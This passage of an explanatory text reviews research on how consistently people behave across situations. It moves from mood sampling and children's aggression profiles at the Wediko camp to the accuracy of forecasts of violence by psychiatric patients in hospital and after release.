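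Diener and Larsen, who were sympathetic to averaging, also conceded that high correlations between averages do not make personality any better at explaining a single response. A college can use Epstein's combined score to predict which applicants will be conscientious over four years in all kinds of work, but the score is much less help to a librarian deciding whether to lend one of them a rare book.

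Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen raised a different objection in 1985, when they reanalysed the Carleton correlations. They argued that the 19 measures did not all belong to one trait, and that groups of related measures correlated more strongly among themselves than the whole set did. The average of 0.13 may therefore combine pairs of behaviours that are clearly related with pairs that are barely related. Mischel and Peake avoided imposing their own idea of the trait by letting students choose what counted as conscientious, but this did not guarantee that tidy hair and prompt homework have a common cause.

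People seem to have some sense of which behaviours go together. Epstein and Teraspulsky (1986) asked people to estimate how closely pairs of behaviours from Newcomb's camp and from Carleton were related. The estimates correlated significantly with the relationships that the original researchers had found. People may still overestimate consistency in general, since they can rank the pairs roughly correctly while setting all the estimates too high. But the ranking is useful to a forecaster, because when pairs of settings differ this much, the average correlation over all of them is a poor guide to one particular pair.

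### Moods in company and alone

Diener and Larsen's study shows how large these differences can be. Each of their 42 students at the University of Illinois wore a watch with an alarm that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. When it sounded, the student recorded on Diener and Larsen's form what he or she was feeling and doing at that moment, and handed in the forms daily so that nobody could complete a week's worth from memory. The researchers compared each student's average reports in three pairs of contrasting situations:

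| What students reported | In company and alone | Novel and typical situations | Work and recreation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Negative feelings | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Positive feelings | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Physical activity | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Productivity | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Feeling sociable | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

All these correlations come from averages of 19 to 57 reports per student in each kind of situation. Averaging produced high correlations for satisfaction with life and fairly high ones for mood, but almost no correlation for sociability. With 42 students, the standard error of a low correlation is about 0.15, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.29 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.10 and 0.92 could not.

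Sociability, for example, was stable within each situation but carried over little between them. After correction for unreliability, students' average sociability in the first three weeks correlated with their average in the last three at 0.71 when they were alone and 0.49 when they were with others. Between the two situations, the corrected correlation was only 0.13. A student who often wants company when she is alone will probably still want it next month, but we can predict little from this about whether she wants more of it during a conversation.

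Single reports were much less consistent. Diener and Larsen estimated that one report of positive feelings in company and one alone would correlate at only 0.10. This is probably too low, because their single-report figures match the Spearman-Brown formula applied in reverse, which is meant for repeated measurements in one setting. Their comparison of odd and even days implies that two reports in the same kind of situation correlated at about 0.29. The formula for two settings then gives about 0.19 for single reports and a limit of about 0.64 for averages. So students' good moods seem to carry over from company to solitude rather better than conscientiousness did between the settings at Carleton.

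Because the same student made the ratings in both situations, habits of filling in forms could have produced the high correlations. Diener and Larsen therefore measured how each student used the numbers on the scale and how much he or she tended to give socially desirable answers. Removing these influences reduced the three-week stability of positive feelings only from 0.79 to 0.76 and changed the correlations between situations very little. Diener and Larsen could not check whether the students' reports of being productive or active matched what other people would have seen.

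The study also gives Bem and Allen some support. Students whose feelings changed more between company and solitude also tended to change more between work and recreation, and between novel and typical situations. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.68, and none was negative. Diener and Larsen calculated these differences from reports of particular moments, so they did not depend on students' opinions of their own consistency. Part of the pattern may arise because a moody student's averages differ more by chance in every comparison, and because the researchers sorted the same reports in all three ways.

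### Traits as distributions of behaviour

From 2001 onwards, William Fleeson used a similar method with more frequent reports, known as experience sampling. Several times a day for two or three weeks, he asked students how talkative, hardworking or friendly they had been recently. The answers varied so much that the typical student behaved like both an introvert and an extravert within a few days. Yet a student's average in one week was very close to their average in the next, with correlations of around 0.9.

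Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of behaviour. A person's acts spread over a wide range, and extraverts differ from introverts mainly in where the centre of that range lies. The width of the range is also fairly stable from week to week, so two people with the same average may differ in how much they vary around it.

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how a person's behaviour can vary widely while their average stays stable. Suppose two reports from the same person at different moments correlate at 0.3. Then 30% of the variance lies between people and 70% within each person, so a person's reports vary more from moment to moment than averages vary from person to person. If each person makes five reports a day, their average over one week's 35 reports will correlate at 0.94 with their average over another week's.

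The same arithmetic can reconcile Mischel's "personality coefficient" with higher figures from later research. In 2009 Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined 15 experience-sampling studies and found that personality questionnaires predicted people's average behaviour with correlations between 0.42 and 0.56. If a questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with people's long-run average behaviour, and their behaviour at one moment correlates at 0.3 with their behaviour at another, the questionnaire will correlate with behaviour at any one moment at 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27. That is within the 0.20 to 0.30 range Mischel described in 1968. In many of these studies, participants both completed the questionnaire and reported their own behaviour, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

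Stable weekly averages do not show whether behaviour carries over to a new setting, because most people's weeks are alike. A student may be talkative two weeks running because she has the same seminars and dinner companions. Fleeson and Mary Kate Law studied this problem in 2015, using observers' ratings as well as people's own reports, and concluded that the stability comes at least partly from the person and not just from repeated situations. The observers also saw the same person's behaviour vary widely, so the variation was not only in people's impressions of themselves.

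Even so, a student's week contains many more kinds of situation than life on a locked ward. She may sit an exam, argue with a flatmate, work a shift in a café and go to a party where she knows nobody. A patient's record may cover three years and still describe only meals, medication rounds and group sessions with the same few dozen people. The average of the student's behaviour over a week is therefore much closer to the "20 settings" row of the table than to the row for 20 acts in one setting.

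## Children's aggression at camp, at home and at school

Averaging over many settings cancels out habits specific to one setting, such as the student's arriving early for chemistry because she likes the lecturer. If such habits are stable, a forecaster could use them instead of the average, and predict that she will be early for chemistry and late for most other things. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked for such habits in children at Wediko, a summer camp in New Hampshire, and published their main results in 1993 and 1994.

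### What the observers recorded

Wediko was a treatment programme as well as a camp. According to Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, the children had a variety of behaviour problems, particularly with aggression and self-control. They were 7 to 13 years old and stayed for six weeks. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours during that time, whereas Hartshorne and May had tested each pupil for about four hours.

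Most earlier researchers, including Newcomb at his own camp, had defined situations by place or activity, such as meals or woodwork. Even a very stable habit in woodwork is of little use for forecasting behaviour at a school that doesn't teach it. Shoda, Mischel and Wright preferred to define situations by what happens between people, which can happen anywhere. They first asked children and staff to describe particular children at the camp, and noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two distinctions emerged from these conditions: whether the encounter was pleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child. The researchers then chose five situations to observe:

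| What happens | Other person | Encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another child teases, provokes or threatens the child | Child | Unpleasant |
| An adult warns the child | Adult | Unpleasant |
| An adult gives the child "time out" from the group's activity | Adult | Unpleasant |
| Another child makes a friendly approach | Child | Pleasant |
| An adult praises the child | Adult | Pleasant |

For each child, they calculated how often he or she responded to each situation with, say, verbal aggression. They then expressed this as a distance from the average for all the children in that situation:

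z = (child's rate − average rate) / standard deviation of the children's rates

The z-scores remove differences in the average level of aggression between situations, and a child's five z-scores make up his if-then profile. For example, a child might be much more aggressive than other children if an adult warns him, but less aggressive than them if another child approaches him in a friendly way.

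To test whether the profiles were stable, the researchers computed each child's profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two. If the ups and downs in a profile were only noise, these correlations would average about zero.

### Two children with the same average

In an invented example, two boys have these scores for verbal aggression:

| Situation | Boy A, first set of occasions | Boy A, second set | Boy B, first set |
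| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child teases | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Adult warns | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Adult gives time out | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Child approaches | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Adult praises | 0.0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A is aggressive mainly towards adults who discipline him, and B mainly towards people who are being nice. Forecasting from their averages alone would give the same prediction for both boys. Their profiles correlate at −1, while A's own two profiles correlate at 0.94, so his pattern is very stable. In a class where the teacher gives warnings all day, A would probably be one of the most verbally aggressive pupils and B would not stand out.

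Two real children at Wediko, Child 9 and Child 28, differed in much the same way. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a figure in a psychology textbook, describes their overall verbal aggression as similar. Child 9 scored more than two standard deviations above average when an adult warned him and below average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28's aggression was highest, relative to the other children's, when another child made a friendly approach. The stability of their profiles was 0.89 for Child 9 and 0.49 for Child 28. Chance could easily account for this difference, because a correlation over five points is very imprecise.

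Two children with the same average on this scale can have different numbers of aggressive incidents. The scale weights praise and teasing equally, although praise provokes far fewer outbursts, and children do not meet the five situations equally often. Mischel and Shoda note that one child may be bullied constantly while another has few encounters of any kind. To predict how many incidents a boy will have at a new school, a forecaster needs to know how often others will provoke him there and how he reacts when they do.

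### How stable the profiles were

The average stability of the children's profiles depended on the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Profile over all five situations | Profile over the three unpleasant ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

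All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, as are the first three in the last column. For verbal aggression and compliance, the profiles were as stable over the three unpleasant situations as over all five, so children differed reliably even in which kind of unpleasant situation led to these behaviours. Praise was a strong situation for physical aggression. Only one child all summer was physically aggressive when an adult praised him, so the researchers could not compute a five-situation profile for that behaviour.

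One criticism of if-then profiles is that they are less stable than averages. The weekly averages of Fleeson's students correlated at around 0.9, about twice the best figure in the table. But an average draws on all the observations, so it would be more stable than a profile even if habits specific to one setting mattered more than general ones.

The Carleton figures can illustrate this. Repeats of the same behaviour correlated at 0.29 and different behaviours at 0.13. If we treat these as correlations between single acts, 13% of the variance comes from differences between people that hold everywhere, 16% from stable differences that belong to one setting, and the remaining 71% from chance. With k observations in each setting, the expected stability of a profile is

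0.16 / (0.16 + 0.71/k)

The corresponding figure for a person's average over the same five settings is

(0.13 + 0.16/5) / (0.13 + 0.16/5 + 0.71/(5k))

| Observations in each setting | Stability of the profile | Stability of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The average is more stable than the profile in every row, although habits specific to one setting account for more of the variance than general differences. The criticism is therefore correct, but it mainly concerns how much observation a profile requires. A school psychologist who sits in on two lessons may get a rough idea of how disruptive a boy is, but will learn little about what sets him off. Even the extensive observation at Wediko produced profiles with a stability below 0.5.

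Mischel and Shoda add that stable profiles necessarily limit consistency between situations, because a child whose score rises in one situation and falls in another changes rank relative to the other children.

Both versions of each profile came from the same camp in the same summer. A boy who swore whenever an adult warned him may have been reacting to two or three counsellors he disliked, so his teacher can't tell from the stability figures whether to expect the same reaction in September.

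### Consistency between situations that share features

At Wediko, as in the older studies, aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict aggression in another. But Shoda, Mischel and Wright found in 1994 that the correlations were higher when the two situations had more features in common. This is close to the theory of shared elements that May proposed in the 1920s, except that the features here are social.

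The five situations form ten pairs. Three pairs share neither the kind of person nor the kind of encounter, and six share one of the two. Only one pair, an adult's warning and an adult's time out, shares both. Evidence about situations alike in both respects therefore depends heavily on this pair. A warning may lead straight to a time out, so one quarrel could supply both observations.

In the 1993 paper, the same researchers remarked that psychologists had "often expected but rarely attained" a link between similarity and consistency. For example, Charles Lord found in 1982 that people's shared judgments of how similar situations were did not predict consistency in conscientiousness. According to Sherman's summary in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior* (2011), the 1993 paper found that consistency depended partly on whether the situations demanded similar competencies. A child who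 can't keep his temper is likely to get into trouble in two situations that both require it, even if they look quite different.

In 2004, Michael Furr and David Funder reported two laboratory studies of whether people behave more consistently when situations are more alike, an effect they wrote "nearly qualifies as a law of human behavior". In the first, each participant twice spent five minutes on a couch with a stranger of the opposite sex. The two situations were designed to be the same, but participants who saw them as more alike behaved more consistently. In the second, they varied whether the conversation partner and the task stayed the same, and behaviour was more consistent when the situations had more in common.

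The second study is the stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how similar the situations were. In the first study, a participant who was chatty once and silent the next time might have decided afterwards that the situations must have differed. The situations may also really have differed, since some strangers are much easier to talk to than others.

Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, studied behavioural consistency in everyday life. On four occasions, 202 students each described a situation from the day before. They then sorted 81 statements about it, such as whether it might cause anxiety, from least to most characteristic, and did a similar sort for their own behaviour. Independent judges also rated the situations from the students' written descriptions. Behaviour was more consistent between situations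 that were more alike, and the students' own view of the similarity predicted consistency especially well.

The method may partly explain that advantage, because the same student described both the situation and the behaviour in one sitting. A student who remembers a lively dinner will probably report both that the situation invited talking and that she talked. The judges' ratings only reduce this problem, because the judges had nothing but the student's account.

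These later studies also measured a different kind of consistency from the one studied at Wediko and Carleton. Sherman uses the term ipsative consistency for the extent to which the behaviours most typical of a person in one situation are also most typical of that person in another. Suppose everyone in a group smiles a lot, argues a little and never shouts, both at lunch and in a seminar. Each person is then perfectly consistent in this sense, even if the people who smile most at lunch smile least in the seminar. Ipsative consistency can therefore be high when the correlation between individuals is only 0.13, or even zero.

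Similar situations can raise ipsative consistency simply because they call for similar behaviour. For example, nearly everyone sits quietly in both a history lecture and a physics lecture. Knowing this helps a forecaster predict what someone will do in a lecture, but not which of 50 students is likely to disrupt it. The first of Furr and Funder's studies largely avoids this problem because everyone was in the same two situations. The Wediko result is directly relevant to choosing between individuals because it concerns the children's rank order, but it covers only five situations at one camp.

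Sherman and his co-authors found that some of the consistency in students' behaviour came from the situations themselves, because one student's four situations resembled each other more than they resembled other students'. People partly choose the situations they are in. Even after the researchers allowed for this similarity, some students were more consistent than others, and these students tended to describe themselves as calm, conservative and consistent in their ethics. *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior* reports that, in repeated surveys, employees whose personality varied less were also steadier in how much they voluntarily helped at work, partly because they saw their work situations as more alike.

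A new job or home can remove this source of consistency. Someone who has always avoided bars and quarrelsome people may seem even-tempered for years, until he can no longer avoid them.

### The theory behind the profiles

In 1995 Mischel and Shoda proposed a theory of why a person's behaviour varies between situations in a stable pattern. They described personality as a network of thoughts and feelings of five kinds: interpretations of people and events, expectations, emotions, goals, and skills and plans. People differ in how readily each of these comes to mind and in how strongly one triggers another. The features of a situation activate some parts of the network, which activate or suppress others, until the person acts. The connections stay the same across situations, but different features activate different parts of the network and so produce different behaviour.

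Suppose someone spills milk on a boy in a cafeteria queue. If he thinks he is being teased, he may expect the others to laugh, and he may get angry and push the person who spilled it. Another boy thinks it was an accident and looks for a napkin. The two may behave identically when a teacher praises them, because nothing in that situation suggests teasing.

Mischel and Shoda also discuss men who are unusually sensitive to rejection. Such a man may be more attentive and romantic than most when he meets someone new, then become controlling or violent when his partner pays attention to somebody else. A friend who saw only the first months could reasonably predict that he would be a kind husband. An average of his behaviour would also be misleading, because it would describe neither phase.

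To check whether a network like this could produce stable profiles, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people in 15 situations. The average stability of the profiles was 0.66, though they say this figure depends on how much randomness they put in. The simulated people also differed in their average behaviour, although nothing in the program represented a general trait. A child may therefore be more aggressive than others overall without having a general trait of aggression. The simulation shows only that a network like this could produce such results.

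They also used profiles to explain why some people feel consistent. When Shoda reanalysed the Carleton data, the students who called themselves consistent in conscientiousness had profiles with a stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. Perhaps the consistent students recognised a pattern in their own behaviour. But Mischel and Peake had already found that such students behaved more steadily when the same situation recurred. Steadier behaviour in each situation also makes the whole profile more stable, so Shoda's result may largely reflect that earlier finding.

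A more serious weakness for forecasting is that the theory doesn't specify which features of a situation matter. Sherman notes that other researchers have made this objection, and Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) argue that the lack of a representative set of situations has held back research on profiles. Researchers can explain almost any stable pattern afterwards by what the situations meant to the person, but a forecaster has to identify the relevant features beforehand. The Wediko researchers identified such features for their camp, but only after asking people who knew the children well.

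### What parents and teachers report

If a boy's aggression depends on who is with him and what they do, adults who see him in different places should disagree about how aggressive he is. Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell (1987) combined 119 studies in which different people had rated the same child's emotional and behavioural problems. The ratings correlated at 0.60 on average when the two people had similar roles, such as two parents or two teachers, and at 0.28 when they had different roles, such as a parent and a teacher. Agreement was somewhat higher for aggression and other disruptive behaviour than for anxiety and withdrawal.

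Andres De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) reviewed 341 later studies and again found an average correlation of 0.28, with 0.30 for disruptive behaviour and 0.25 for problems such as anxiety and low mood. Their average also includes children's reports about themselves, so it doesn't isolate the difference between home and school any better than the earlier 0.28 did.

These correlations are low given that parents and teachers usually base their ratings on weeks or months of contact, which should average out much of the chance variation in single acts. With a correlation of 0.28, a school that used parents' ratings to forecast teachers' ratings would explain only about 8% of the variance.

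But the figure mixes two kinds of disagreement. The child may behave differently at home, or the parent and teacher may judge the same behaviour differently. A mother may compare her son with his quiet sister, while the teacher compares him with 25 classmates and needs him to sit still. Even if he behaved the same way in both places, their ratings would not match perfectly.

The correlation between informants in the same setting gives a rough way to allow for this. Suppose that two adults who see a child in one setting disagree only because of their own errors, that parents and teachers make errors of the same size, and that these errors are unrelated. The correction for attenuation then gives

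0.28 / 0.60 = 0.47

as the correlation between the child's typical behaviour at home and at school. This is close to the limit of 0.45 that the Carleton figures implied for long-run behaviour in two settings, though the behaviour and the ages are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

But these assumptions are doubtful. Two parents discuss their child and may share a mistaken view, which would make 0.60 too high as a measure of their accuracy. If the correct figure were 0.45, the result would rise to 0.62. However, parents and teachers also talk to each other, and a boy's reputation may influence them both. That would raise the 0.28 even if he behaved quite differently at home and at school. We can't tell from ratings alone how much of the disagreement comes from real differences in the child's behaviour.

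### Watching the same child with different adults

De Los Reyes, David Henry, Patrick Tolan and Lauren Wakschlag (2009) compared parents' and teachers' ratings with direct observation of 327 preschool children. In a laboratory, each child did tasks designed to bring out disruptive behaviour, some with a parent and some with an examiner. The children fell into four groups: rarely disruptive, disruptive only with the parent, disruptive only with the examiner, and disruptive with both.

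Disruptive behaviour that appeared only with the parent was related to the parent's ratings, and disruptive behaviour that appeared only with the examiner was related to the teacher's. When a child was disruptive with both the parent and the examiner, the parent and the teacher both tended to report problems. Differences in how impaired the children were, or in how well their parents handled them, did not explain the pattern.

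So at least part of the disagreement between parents and teachers reflects real differences in how the child behaves, though we can't tell from the study how large that part is. The children were also with an examiner in a laboratory, not with a teacher and classmates. Still, if a mother says that her daughter is impossible and the teacher has never noticed anything, the study is a good reason not to assume that one of them is wrong.

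Observers at Wediko used the same system in all five situations, so the different standards of parents and teachers can't explain the low consistency there. But direct observation doesn't always produce low correlations. Sherman cites a laboratory study by Funder and Randall Colvin (1991), in which people who were expressive in their gestures and manner during a first conversation tended to be expressive in a debate too. The correlation was 0.53, even though people were on average more expressive in the debate. Expressiveness probably depends less than aggression does on what other people do, and both tasks involved talking to someone in a laboratory.

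People can also behave differently towards different children in the same place. Wright, Audry Zakriski and Margaret Drinkwater (1999) again studied children at Wediko, comparing groups whose scores on standard rating scales showed different kinds of problems. The groups differed both in how the people around them behaved and in how they reacted. A high rating for aggression may describe a boy whom others constantly provoke, or one who lashes out at the slightest cause. A quieter class might solve most of the first boy's problem, but it would probably help the second much less.

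## Violence in secure hospitals and after release

Researchers cannot easily compare how patients behave in secure hospitals with how they behave after release, because the hospitals keep the patients they consider dangerous. A 1966 US Supreme Court ruling produced an exception.

### The Baxstrom patients

New York State kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his maximum sentence ended. The US Supreme Court ruled that the state had to give him a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. New York then moved 967 patients from such hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. These patients were reputed to be among the most dangerous in the state, and the receiving hospitals set up secure wards and trained their staff in judo.

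According to Monahan, these precautions were largely unnecessary. Over the next four years, only 20% of the patients assaulted anyone, in hospital or outside, and only 3% went back to a hospital for the criminally insane. Researchers also followed 121 patients who had left hospital altogether. Over an average of two and a half years, courts convicted nine of them of a crime, and only one of a violent crime. A similar ruling in Pennsylvania in 1971 freed another 438 patients, and researchers found that 14% of them had harmed someone within four years.

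The figures suggest that New York had locked up many people who were not especially violent. They do not show whether psychiatrists could tell the dangerous patients from the others, because everyone in the group had the same label. Researchers would have needed similar patients whom the hospitals had judged safe to calculate a correlation. Most of the 967 moved only to another kind of hospital, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how they would have behaved living independently.

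Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza later looked for differences within the group using a Legal Dangerousness Scale, which combined a patient's juvenile record, number of arrests, convictions for violence and the seriousness of the original offence. Of 20 former patients whom the police had arrested for violent crimes, 17 were under 50 and had a score of 5 or more. But for every violent patient in that category, at least two others had not been violent, so Steadman and Cocozza concluded that the best forecast was still that no patient would be violent.

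### Forecasts with a comparison group

Harry Kozol and his colleagues (1972) studied almost 600 offenders. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each one independently, and the team gave psychological tests and compiled a full history. During five years in the community, 34.7% of those the team had predicted to be dangerous committed a serious assault, compared with 8% of the rest.

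Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, gives the sizes of the two groups as 49 and 386, which makes it possible to reconstruct the results:

| | Serious assault | No serious assault | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted dangerous | 17 | 32 | 49 |
| Predicted not dangerous | 31 | 355 | 386 |
| Total | 48 | 387 | 435 |

For a table like this, the correlation between forecast and outcome is

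r = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

where a and b are the two numbers in the first row and c and d those in the second. For Kozol's patients it is 0.27.

Monahan emphasised that the team was wrong about two out of three people it called dangerous. Mossman replied that it was right about 92% of those it called safe. Both were correct, but the table also shows that 31 of the 48 violent people came from the "safe" group, nearly twice as many as from the "dangerous" group, because the "safe" group was so much larger.

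Cocozza and Steadman (1976) got a much worse result with 257 men in New York who were unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists examined each man and judged 60% of them to be dangerous. In hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" men were assaultive, compared with 36% of the others. After release, police arrested 14% of the "dangerous" men for a violent offence and 16% of the others. If the 60:40 split also held among the released men, the correlations were about 0.06 in hospital and −0.03 outside. Neither differs reliably from zero.

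The Patuxent Institution in Maryland reported a larger difference. Courts had released 286 patients against staff advice and 135 with staff support. Within three years, about 42% of those released against advice had committed a new offence, compared with 7% of the others, a correlation of about 0.35. But these figures included non-violent offences. The patients released with staff support also continued treatment as outpatients while on parole, so treatment, rather than the accuracy of the staff's forecasts, may explain part of the difference.

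These three correlations, 0.27, −0.03 and 0.35, are based on different kinds of offender and different definitions of failure, so we can't use them to work out which team was best at judging people. They suggest that a long and thorough examination doesn't guarantee a correlation above 0.4.

### From military medicine to a Toronto clinic

The "sound barrier" at 0.40 came from "Success Is Predictable", R. Arthur's 1971 review of forecasts of military performance. Arthur observed that adding more information about an individual did little to raise the correlation above that level.

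Monahan quoted this observation while arguing that forecasts of violence relied too much on fixed or lasting characteristics, such as age, sex, criminal record and psychiatric history. He cited Mischel's 1968 book for the same pattern in other behaviour. The figure summarised experience in another field, and Monahan used it as a warning about forecasting violence. Several researchers in Toronto soon found that their own forecasts fell far below that figure.

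In 1978 the Metropolitan Toronto Forensic Service assessed 598 people for the courts, most of them before trial, on charges ranging from minor theft to murder. A team of five interviewed each person, and each member rated on a four-point scale how dangerous the person was to others. Two years later, researchers collected records of new charges, misconduct in prison and incidents in psychiatric hospitals. Three criminology students then rated how dangerous each person's record was. Sepejak, Menzies and colleagues, in *Clinical Predictions of Dangerousness*, reported these correlations between the forecasts and the students' average ratings:

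| Who made the forecast | Correlation with the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Psychiatrists | 0.20 |
| Psychologists | 0.17 |
| Correctional officers | 0.12 |
| Nurses | 0.08 |
| Social workers | 0.03 |

The differences between professions may not mean much, since the correlations for the four psychiatrists alone ranged from 0.03 to 0.28. Averaging the whole team's ratings gave a correlation of 0.09, lower than the psychiatrists' 0.20, but the full team had rated only 113 of the people in the analysis, so chance could easily explain the difference.

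The researchers excluded about a third of the original sample, mostly people with no new incidents on record, because they could not tell whether these people had behaved well or had moved somewhere the records didn't cover. This was cautious, but if most of those excluded had behaved well, the analysis omitted many of the best outcomes and the correlations may be too low.

Webster, Sepejak and colleagues, in *The Reliability and Validity of Dangerous Behavior Predictions*, tried to improve on this. They used a seven-point scale, told the clinicians that someone would check their forecasts, and had two trained coders watch the interviews from behind a one-way mirror. The coders' forecasts had correlations of 0.23 and 0.18 with the outcome after two years. The correlation for the four psychiatrists together was 0.19, almost the same as before.

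One of the psychiatrists reached a correlation of 0.49 but had assessed only 34 of the people in the analysis. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.71, and this was the best of four results, the worst of which was −0.01. It is therefore weak evidence that this psychiatrist would judge future releases better than the others.

Webster and colleagues considered a correlation of 0.20 fairly good for such a difficult task. They pointed out that even students' mid-term and final examination marks can be expected to correlate at only about 0.70. Students have every reason to show what they know, whereas a person facing trial may have good reasons to hide it. The Toronto clinicians also had to make a forecast about everybody, even when they had no firm opinion, after one short interview, often at an unusually bad time in the person's life.

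They also suggested that forecasts based on traits may never pass a "sound barrier" at a correlation of about 0.40, and cited Mischel, Bem and Allen, and Mischel and Peake in support. Three of the Toronto researchers, Robert Menzies, Christopher Webster and Diana Sepejak, titled a 1985 chapter "Hitting the Forensic Sound Barrier". By then people were applying the same limit to predictions of military performance, students' conscientiousness and violence by psychiatric patients.

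A later Toronto follow-up did exceed it in one respect. The researchers tracked 162 people for six years and found that accuracy depended on who made the forecast, whom it concerned, and where the person was during the follow-up. The highest correlation, 0.53, was for forecasts of behaviour in psychiatric hospitals made with a rating scale. This figure is probably somewhat inflated because it is the best of many results. The outcome was also easier to measure in hospitals, where staff see and record far more of what people do than the police in a large city can.

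### The same patients on the ward and outside

To find out how well behaviour on the ward predicts behaviour after release, researchers have to measure violence in both settings in the same patients. The accuracy of clinicians' forecasts doesn't show this, because clinicians can also draw on a patient's criminal record, his age and what he says in an interview.

Hoptman, Yates and colleagues (1999), in *Clinical Prediction of Assaultive Behavior Among Male Psychiatric Patients*, counted assaults by 183 men over 12 weeks in a maximum-security hospital in New York and looked up each man's past arrests. The number of assaults correlated at 0.21 with the number of arrests for violent offences. Because 92% of the men had at least one such arrest, the correlation might be higher in a more varied group.

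Assaults on the ward correlated just as strongly with arrests for non-violent offences, at 0.22. The link may therefore reflect a general tendency to get into trouble more than a specific tendency to attack people. The arrests also came before the ward assaults, whereas deciding on release means predicting behaviour outside from behaviour on the ward.

The same study also included forecasts within a single setting. When each patient had been on the ward for two weeks, his psychiatrist predicted whether he would assault someone there in the first three months of his stay. Of the 66 men whom the psychiatrists expected to commit an assault, 36 did, compared with 24 of the other 117, which is a correlation of 0.35. The difference between 0.35 and 0.21 is in the direction we would expect from earlier research on consistency, but it is not purely an effect of changing the setting, because the psychiatrists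 knew more about the patients than how they had behaved on the ward.

Steadman and Morrissey (1982), in *Predicting Violent Behavior*, built separate equations to predict assaults in hospital and assaults after release. They based the equations on the social backgrounds, criminal histories and previous mental hospital stays of 257 men in New York who were under indictment for a serious crime and unfit to stand trial. The equations produced many errors when tested on two other groups, of 282 and 250 men, and assaults in the community seemed even harder to predict than those in hospital.

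Violence at home before a hospital stay may predict violence after discharge better than violence on the ward does. In *A prospective study of violence by psychiatric patients after hospital discharge*, researchers telephoned 430 patients two weeks after they had left hospital. Patients who had been violent in the month before admission were nine times as likely as the others to have been violent since discharge, often towards the same people as before. The patients were living in the community in both periods, so this forecast does not rely on their behaviour on the ward.

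The ratio of nine makes the link look stronger than a correlation would, because only 16 of the 430 patients reported violence. If one patient in five had been violent before admission, which is a guess, about 13% of those patients and 1.4% of the others were violent afterwards, and the correlation is only 0.24. With so few cases, the true ratio could also be quite different from nine.

Moving from the ward to the community can also change which patients are more violent. Nicholls (1997), in *Comparing Risk Assessments with Female and Male Civil Psychiatric Patients*, studied 279 involuntary patients at a large Canadian hospital. Men and women were about equally likely to be violent on the ward, but men were significantly more likely to be violent after discharge. Staff could not have predicted this difference from behaviour on the ward alone.

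### What changes when a patient leaves

Staff who rely on the ward record misjudge which patients are more dangerous because some patients depend on the ward more than others. If release made every patient more violent to the same degree, their ranking from least to most violent would stay the same.

At the hospital that Hoptman and colleagues studied, nurses handed out antipsychotic medication, and 71% of the patients with complete records took all of theirs for 12 weeks. One man may be calm because he takes his medication and another because he is rarely violent anyway. They can look alike on the ward, but the difference matters if both stop taking medication at home. *Psychiatric Symptoms and Alcohol Use in Community Violence* cites earlier research that linked the combination of missed medication and substance use to violence across different diagnoses.

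Patients in a secure hospital also have no access to alcohol. Hoptman and colleagues found that men with both schizophrenia and a history of substance abuse were more often assaultive even on the ward. So part of the risk in this group may come from something other than intoxication, such as impulsiveness, which staff can observe. But staff can't observe how a patient behaves when drunk, and his past may be the only evidence of that.

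A patient's most likely victims are often not on the ward. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* cites a study of patients in emergency commitment who admitted they were considering violence. In 77% of cases, the intended victim was a family member. A patient who is dangerous only to a relative can spend years in hospital without showing staff any sign of it.

In the best-known example, a client told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman who had rejected him. He was not violent for the next two months, while she was away on holiday, but he murdered her shortly after she came home. His two months of good behaviour provided almost no information about his risk of violence, because the situation in which he was dangerous had not arisen. Past violence can also be a poor guide to later behaviour. People who murder their spouses very rarely reoffend, partly because the person with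 whom they were in conflict is dead.

A man who punches another patient on the ward might use a knife or a gun outside. His attacks could then be much more serious without being more frequent, so comparing the number of incidents in the two settings would not show the change.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes used to test them. Webster and colleagues noted that judges who saw the clinicians' opinions may have sent the people who sounded most dangerous to prison or hospital, where they had less opportunity for violence. If so, a correct forecast would look like a false alarm. Selective release and unrecorded violence also lower correlations, as explained earlier.

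*Violence by people discharged from acute psychiatric inpatient facilities* (1998), part of the American MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, followed 1,136 patients for a year after discharge. Every ten weeks, researchers asked the patients and people who knew them about any violence. They also checked police and hospital records, so they could find many incidents that never led to an arrest.

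### Matching past and future situations

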